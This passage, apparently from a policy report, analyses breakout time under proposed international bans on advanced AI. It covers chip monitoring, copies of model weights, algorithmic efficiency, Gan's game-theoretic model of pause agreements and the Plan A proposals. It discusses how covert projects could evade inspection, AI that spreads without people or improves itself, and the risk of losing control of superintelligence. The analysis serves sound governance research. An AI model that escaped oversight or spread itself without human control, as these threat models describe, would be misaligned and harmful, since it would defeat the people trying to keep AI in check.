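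The civilian use of AI chips is a greater difficulty. Google and Meta use them to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and cloud companies rent them to businesses of every kind. Power-station fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but the owner of a chip that ranks advertisements can use it in a training run by changing the software. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that chips resemble the technologies in the dead zone.

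Chips for training AI models may become somewhat easier to tell apart from chips for running them. Huawei designed one version of its current chip for the stage at which a finished model reads a user's request, and gave it slower memory. Chips like that are probably less useful for training. But most of the world's existing chips can do both, and a ban on the best training chips would also deprive companies of the chips they most want for other work.

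Permitted chips can also shorten the time a country needs to produce more, because AI running on them can help engineers design better chips and the machines that make them. A reactor, by contrast, does nothing to improve a country's centrifuges. EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks today's coding agents could already help write it. More capable systems might replace some physical experiments with simulation. The group considers how much AI would speed up this work one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast, since engineers would still have to test materials and build the machines.

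Lithography machines are more like nuclear centrifuges than chips are, because there are few of them, they have one main purpose, and a single company makes nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors could track a few hundred machines a year far more easily than millions of chips. But limits on the machines would delay only a defector that needed new chips, and the governments most able to build dangerous AI already have large stocks of chips.

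## How do model weights and known algorithms affect AI breakout time?

The number of chips a defector has largely determines how long it would need to train a banned model. If the model already exists, the defector may not have to train anything. A government that has deleted an AI model can restore it from a copy of the file, whereas it would have to make a new nerve gas shell after destroying its last one.

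Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, roughly what a cheap portable drive holds. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

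A few chips can serve only a few users at a time, but they would be enough if a single copy of the model could do great harm. If the danger comes from running huge numbers of copies at once, the defector would still need a data centre, although it could skip the training.

### A ban before or after the model exists

Until somebody has trained a dangerous model, a ban can work by controlling large clusters of chips, because a defector would need the chips, staff and time for a training run. Once the model exists, a defector that has kept a copy could break out in almost no time. The other parties could rule this out only by verifying that every copy was gone, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem.

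Ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights, because developers load them onto many chips at once and save versions along the way. Inspectors could not be sure of accounting for every copy even with tamper-proof logs of the whole process, since someone might extract the weights from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. Inspectors would have to keep watching the developer and every cluster able to run the model, including very small ones. Someone might also have taken a copy off-site before the inspectors arrived.

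A government that deletes its model weights could still suffer from suspicion that it kept a copy, just as suspicion about stocks Iraq had already destroyed helped to justify a war. Inspectors in Iraq could look for factories and chemical traces, but a deleted file leaves no comparable evidence. A hidden file also doesn't decay, unlike the chemical agents in Syria's buried barrels.

Barnett's argument is strongest if the other parties need to be nearly certain that no hidden copies of the model remain. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never been certain about each other's stocks, and most still comply. They can tolerate some doubt because a few hidden shells would not decide a war. Parties to an AI agreement could tolerate similar doubt only if a few hidden copies of the model would do limited harm.

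Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept verification; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
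| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new and more efficient kinds of AI; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run and spread without people |

Everything in the last row is knowledge or software, while the reversible problems are mostly political. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and a problem rated "reversible" may still take a long time to reverse. The Soviet Union, for example, resisted foreign inspectors for decades before it accepted them in the 1980s. Barnett also warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do.

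### Published weights as a starting point

Some developers publish their models' weights. The best of these open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Developers can catch up quickly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho recalls that DeepSeek seemed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

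If a developer shares weights with a small group, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, though Barnett thinks they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can realistically withdraw it.

A defector could therefore start from a published model. It could train the model further, or use the model's output to train another one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute, according to Ho. Such savings help a defector match an existing model but are much less useful for surpassing it.

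How much published weights shorten breakout time depends on where a ban sets its limit. Barnett's preferred agreement would let people keep running today's models, on the view that these are not catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one, so a published model just below the limit could be a serious problem. If negotiating a ban took two years and developers kept publishing at the present pace, the public would probably have models at least as good as today's best closed ones before the ban took effect.

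### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

A defector with no copy of the banned model would have to train one, but better methods keep reducing the compute this takes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a standard knowledge test. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

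That range is too wide to plan a ban around. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a training run of the same length will take about 11,000 chips in two years, which would still need a large data centre. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the run will take about 28 chips, which would fit in a small room.

The two ends of the range come from studies that measured different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues,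 combined many tests into one scale of ability and gives an estimate between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research, gives 2 to 6.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher's data, 2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) | – |
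| Scher's own expectation, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Scher measured how quickly later developers could match a level of ability that somebody had already reached. This is usually easier than reaching it first, because a follower knows that it is possible and can learn from the earlier model's output. The higher rates may therefore apply to someone who defects from a ban when a dangerous model already exists. Scher's figures do not measure how quickly a defector could build the first one.

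Scarce data explain much of the remaining disagreement. Many companies do not publish how much compute they use, so researchers often have only a few models to draw a trend from. Scher's estimates for separate levels of ability run from about 2× a year to about 30,000×, and some rest on two models. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong objected that Scher had included models whose developers were known for using compute wastefully, which would make their successors look unusually efficient. Scher removed those two models, and the average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that they did not drive the result but still thought the method unreliable. The reader's forecast for the following year implied a reduction of about 13×, which Scher also considered quite likely.

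Statistical assumptions can matter as much as the data. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports a criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Some developers also train their models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure ability, which makes progress look faster than it is.

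Some of the gains may also be out of reach for a project with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the type of network it replaced. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result in a very small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Extending the trend to the largest runs of recent years gives a more than 20,000-fold reduction in compute. Nearly all of that comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

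If this is right, a covert project training on a small cluster would gain much less from known methods than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments were tiny, and the largest figure depends on extending their trend to runs about 100,000 times bigger. They also left out later stages of training and did not test better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. A defector could copy good training data as easily as weights.

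### Limits on research

An agreement can't withdraw a published method, but it could try to stop researchers from finding better ones. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise, dangerous models would eventually need so little compute that inspectors could not find the clusters training them. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough. Barnett would also restrict research on training spread over many small sites, because such training could weaken rules that apply only to large sites.

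Checking such restrictions would mean monitoring people as well as buildings. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of a secret research programme too. Even a government with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none.

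Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the most capable AI, because others might notice if several of them disappeared into secret work. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, even though the programme had a huge staff. AI researchers are better known abroad than Soviet microbiologists were, but a secret AI programme could be much smaller.

Restrictions on research would also be harder to define than a limit on centrifuges. If most of the progress comes from better data, a rule against new algorithms would miss much of it. A rule that also covered data would restrict much ordinary commercial work, since companies collect and clean data to improve permitted products too.

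### AI that does the research

Tracking researchers would achieve much less if AI could do their work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) observed that countries can probably see and sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects as long as the projects need many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Barnett's later paper describes one way this could happen. A model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress without a large training run. A defector with a copy could use it to find more efficient methods, train a better model with them, and repeat. The defector's breakout time could then be very short, even with far too few chips by today's standards.

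This argument assumes that AI can do most of the research and that progress does not depend on large amounts of compute. Researchers often describe the feedback with a number, r, called the returns to research, where doubling all the research effort so far multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because each improvement helps produce a larger one, but the acceleration fades if r is below 1.

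Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many are too low because they assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year. But Ho also thinks they attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort, which would make them too high. Ho leans against a runaway acceleration, yet puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year, once AI has automated AI research, at around 15%, which is high for a government deciding whether to rely on a ban.

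A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A defector with few chips could use those advances without repeating the work, but it might lack the compute to test new ones of similar importance.

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

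The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

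In a November 2026 interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, similarly called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That does not establish how much faster the research now goes. AI can contribute a great deal to research without making it faster than before if the problems are also getting harder, and METR's lowest figure for Anthropic, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

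Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June 2026. This is a measure of effort, and it does not mean research goes four times as fast, because much of the agents' work may be of little value. The agents also use a lot of compute. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use agents most each use more than $7,000 worth a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A defector with few chips could not run agents on that scale for many researchers, and would also need chips for its experiments.

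These companies have some of the largest stocks of chips in the world, so their experience is a poor guide to what a small covert project could do. A test called InnovationEval is a better guide. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave leading models thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's benefit. This early version of the test covered only one technique, but it suggests that in October 2026 a defector could not yet have relied on AI alone to invent better methods.

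## Does the breakout time of an AI agreement shrink while it is kept?

While Iran kept to its nuclear deal, its breakout time stayed at about a year because the deal capped its centrifuges and uranium. Under a pause in AI development, breakout time could shrink even if nobody cheats. If two countries stop developing better models but keep buying chips to serve ordinary customers, the time each would need to break the agreement and develop a better model will shrink every month.

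*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly an AI agreement's breakout time would shrink and when the agreement would stop being worthwhile. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote the paper partly to test a proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China. In the main example, a planned 36-month pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

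The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The leader has just built AI that can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The two countries agree to stop at this point and do only safety research.

Gan measures breakout time by catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if it went ahead while the leader stood still. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

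T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose u is 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and δ is 0.132. The logarithm of 4.9 is about 1.59, and dividing that by 0.132 gives 12 months. At its original speed the follower would have closed the gap in six months, but it slows down as it has less left to learn from the leader.

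The 12 months are an input to the model. They come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. From the lead and the catch-up time, Gan calculates the implied share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. It is 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, a six-month lead implies 81%.

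Measurements give some support for the lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models, the best of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October. The year needed to catch up is much harder to check, because no leader has ever halted.

### Why the time falls during the pause

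Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year has twice the research capacity it had at the start, and its catch-up time is 8.61 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, its catch-up time is 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by less than half in the first year because the follower learns no faster from the leader's frozen models.

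Inspectors comparing the two countries' models would not see the breakout time shrink, because the gap between the models stays the same. A detection deadline that was short enough at the start can also become too long. If the parties planned to detect any breach within a year, and the follower began cheating at month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

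### What each country would pay for monitoring

The response window is catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example. Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome to find how short the window can get before the agreement fails.

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
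| One advances in secret and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 for the defector, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks out unanswered. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A successful defector gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

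If the other country detects the breach in time, it restarts and both race, so the defector gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average 2.5, the same as complying. With a 12-month window, inspectors could achieve this at a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, taking 31 months on average to find a violation.

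This is a weak kind of security. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and the calculation assumes that the government cares only about average payoffs. A country worried about a reckless rival would want better odds, but by Gan's formula, cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause.

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and in the main example monitoring costs each of them 27 times the monthly detection rate, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterring a breach requires a rate of 0.383 divided by the response window in months. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5 and measures how tempting a breach is. The two rates are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the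 agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspections could still deter a breach after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Even before month 18.9, the result shows only that a pause could last, because if each government expects the other to race, racing is the best choice for both, however good the monitoring.

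In this model, ending a pause early makes a catastrophe much more likely. The chance of one is 80% if both countries race from the start, 27% after a 12-month pause and 2.3% after a 36-month pause. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country completes its development. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower has finished too, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79% instead of 7%.

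### What changes the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
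| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would stay worthwhile for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, the planned restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up.

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months, and a delay of 5.11 months, the gap between the initial catch-up time and the critical window, would prevent it from starting at all. This is worrying because Britain, France and Germany took about six years to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. Restarting an AI programme should be quicker, because a country needs nobody else's consent and still has its chips and staff. But a government would first have to believe the evidence, and Gan assumes that every finding is true and public.

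Matched safety research helps the agreement last because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, the risk left after a full 36-month pause would fall by 32%. Gan applies the same percentage cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Checking the safety research would also add cost, but the agreement would still last longer than in the main example unless monitoring costs rose by more than 27%.

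When the leader expects to win a race, the follower has less reason to keep the agreement. If the leader's share of control is 55%, the follower gets less from both pausing and racing but still gains just as much from a successful breach, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring. At 60%, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 2.9.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

A follower that relies on its own research catches up faster than one that relies on diffusion, because its research speeds up as its compute grows and does not slow as the gap closes. Gan keeps the six-month gap and varies how strong the follower's own research is.

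| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research speed compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last worthwhile month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never worth it |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | Never worth it |

The follower in the last row would repeat the leader's last six months of work with more compute than the leader had at the time. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. But even this agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

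The follower in the main example may be weaker than China. It does research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while Epoch AI estimates that China has roughly a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, China falls between the follower in the second row, which has the equivalent of about 7% of the leader's compute, and the one in the third, which has about 18%. Both catch up in well under a year. Either China would get much less research out of each chip than the United States does, which is possible since its chips are worse and belong to many companies, or a year is too long an estimate of the time China would need to catch up.

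If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the defector ahead, and monitoring cannot prevent that. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to decide the contest. If a lead equal to the first six months of full-speed progress is enough, the pause is never worthwhile. If it takes 12 months of progress, the pause is worthwhile until month 12.4. Schell and Schelling disagreed about how large a lead is decisive, and the model does not settle that question either.

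### How far to trust the date

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the monitoring cost is only illustrative, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The fall in catch-up time depends on only two assumptions, that the follower's own research benefits from compute and that compute keeps growing.

The payoff table gives racing a 40% chance of catastrophe, whereas the development scenario behind the model gives it 80%. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart and race. The follower would know this, so at first no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. If racing carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the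 threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. Both cases are worse for an agreement than the main example, whose risk lies between them.

The leader might cheat too, and Gan has no equally good way to calculate how much time the follower would have to respond, because a leader has nobody to catch up with. Gan fixes this window at 12 months, although the leader's compute is also growing. If the window shrinks along with the follower's, and a leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to win, the date moves earlier, from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the leader wins only by completing its development, the date doesn't change.

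Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, which does not follow from the rest of the model. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. Once the follower passes the leader's frozen level, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The breach would succeed only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something like coerce the leader or disable its programme.

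Diffusion in the model is gradual, but a follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up as soon as it could run them. The model also leaves out improvements in known methods during the pause, which would shorten catch-up time further unless the agreement stopped that research too. Monitoring in the model costs only money, whereas Coe and Vaynman found that states often refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors might learn.

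### Is compute growing as fast as the model assumes?

The world's stock of compute has been growing less than fourfold a year, so it takes more than six months to double. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By November, Epoch AI was reporting growth of 2.6-fold in a year. Growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed since 2023 and may be slowing further, but Epoch AI cautions that the further slowdown is not statistically significant and might only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

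Individual companies have matched Gan's assumption. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. But OpenAI could grow this fast only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading companies use most of those chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Fourfold annual growth is therefore probably too high an assumption for two countries over a three-year pause.

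Slower compute growth would make catch-up time fall more slowly and delay the date. Gan reports that compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date more than the other inputs varied in the same test. But the follower's growth rate matters most, and world growth is a poor guide to it because China's compute could grow faster or slower than the world's, depending on export controls and its own chip factories. A pause might also change how many chips companies buy, which Gan leaves out. They might buy fewer if they had no new models to train, or more if they could compete only by serving customers.

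Chip counts may also understate what a covert project could do if AI agents did most of its research. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as computing capacity and faster than Gan assumes compute grows.

### The danger of a late collapse

The chips that shorten breakout time would also be available to everyone if the agreement ended. AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder", more often known as a compute overhang, and warns that it could lead to extremely fast AI development once an agreement dissolved. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a race after such a collapse would be faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never paused. How much this matters depends on the danger without a pause. For someone who thinks AI would almost certainly destroy humanity anyway, a faster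 race adds little risk. But if the risk would otherwise be about 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept development slow, the extra chips could raise it dramatically.

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), reaches a more favourable conclusion about a single developer that pauses and then resumes. With more compute, the developer passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time exposed to the risks of each. In that model, growing compute can make a pause safer if the pause starts before month 12.8 of development. A later pause raises the risk because the developer spends it with a more dangerous model. The result for early pauses assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, as people worried about an overhang tend to think, resuming with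 more compute could add risk.

In the agreement game, Gan assumes that a race carries a 40% risk no matter when it begins. If unused compute raised that risk, both countries would have more reason to keep the pause, but a country that caught its rival cheating would also have more reason not to restart. If the risk rose above about 53% and the other payoffs stayed the same, that country would rather let its rival win than race, so its threat to restart would no longer deter cheating.

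## Can an AI agreement be designed for a long breakout time?

No international ban on advanced AI is in force, but researchers published several detailed proposals for one in 2025 and 2026, and these treat breakout time very differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts that a defector might break out quickly and relies on inspectors to catch it. A proposal from September 2026 would hold AI two to three years short of the danger level. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow far more chips than exist today, which could make a breakout extremely fast. However, it would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed.

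The worry behind all of them is that people could lose control of AI, especially superintelligence, which means AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

### A cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many calculations developers may use to train a model.

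| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale under the agreement. People could keep using existing models.

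The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would have to track down existing chips, because each government would assume the other was hiding some. The agreement would also restrict AI research, so that better methods did not keep shrinking the clusters inspectors had to find.

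Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could be quick because the chips would still exist. If the parties scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might take a decade or more to build what it needed. Their agreement would keep the chips so that people can still use today's AI, and they expect strong verification and the will to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning time.

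North Korea's freeze also relied on inspectors to make up for a short breakout time. The freeze lasted eight years, but other governments did not stop North Korea when it expelled the inspectors. The MIRI draft provides for responses that range from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project, but governments might not use them. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty did not exist in 2025 and suggest starting with transparency measures.

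Scrapping the chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable. A government with 100,000 secret chips would be far behind the leading companies today, but it might have the strongest AI project in the world if everyone else had given up their chips. Schelling similarly feared that the first few bombs would decide a war between disarmed countries.

### A margin of two to three years

The proposal of September 2026 follows the Iran deal more closely. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological attack. Negotiators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, and set the limit so that this took at least two to three years. Because AI speeds up AI research, the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than the fifth before it. The limit would therefore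 have to be well below the danger level.

Because the estimate is so uncertain, the author would aim for three years so that governments have at least one in practice. Aiming for one year could leave them with only four months.

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips, and they could change either limit later. For example, the body running the agreement could order companies to delete their best permitted models if somebody leaked a much better training method, or cut the number of chips anyone may hold if somebody published the weights of a model above the limit.

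In September the author thought AI was only one or two years from fully automating its own improvement, so the agreement would have to start by reducing existing AI capabilities. The author's instinct was to delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion could not set anyone back further than the best open models, which the author thought were six to eight months behind, so it would add only months to the breakout time. The rest would have to come from limits on chips and research.

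The hardest part would be measuring breakout time. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and uranium, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how long it would take to build dangerous AI. Inspectors also have no reliable way to verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Whenever the estimated breakout time got shorter, governments would have to make companies destroy more of their best products.

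The Iran deal collapsed largely for reasons that had little to do with its breakout target, so choosing the right target was not enough to save it.

### More chips and slower software

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario running to 2040 that is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down just before AI can rapidly improve itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, one of the plan's authors, wants the development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

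Alexander (2026), who wrote a little of Plan A, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would track down about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities until it reached the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause and use AIs at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

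During this time the number of chips would keep growing, but the agreement would hold back improvements in algorithms, because governments can guard or destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Extra chips would also let developers choose safer designs that need more compute. Today's models often write out their reasoning in words, which people can check. Future models might reason with less compute in a form nobody can read. With ten times as many chips, developers could keep using readable reasoning even though it takes more compute.

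The plan would require companies to publish their training methods so that rivals and the public could spot dangerous work as it happened. Covert projects could also use this information, and one of the plan's authors estimated how much they would gain at three levels of openness.

| Approach | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information available to the public |
|---|---|---|
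| Companies publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The authors prefer the first approach and accept the leaks. One author's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could obtain about 0.5% of the world's compute. Another thinks there is about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. A third thinks there is about a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

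Plan A assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. Half a per cent of that is a million, more than half of the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so they would track down existing chips as well as new ones. One of Plan A's authors concedes that the more chips there are, the larger the share inspectors must account for to rule out a covert project of a given size.

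Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, thinks the share matters more. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that if a small covert project could reach superintelligence in two years, the inspected projects could do so in a few months. They could speed up as needed to stay ahead, which they could not do under a complete halt. This is a good answer to the fear that a rival will use a covert project to dominate everyone else. It is less convincing about the fear that a covert project will lose control of its AI, because that could happen even if other projects were ahead. Speeding up would also use up some of the time the agreement was meant to provide.

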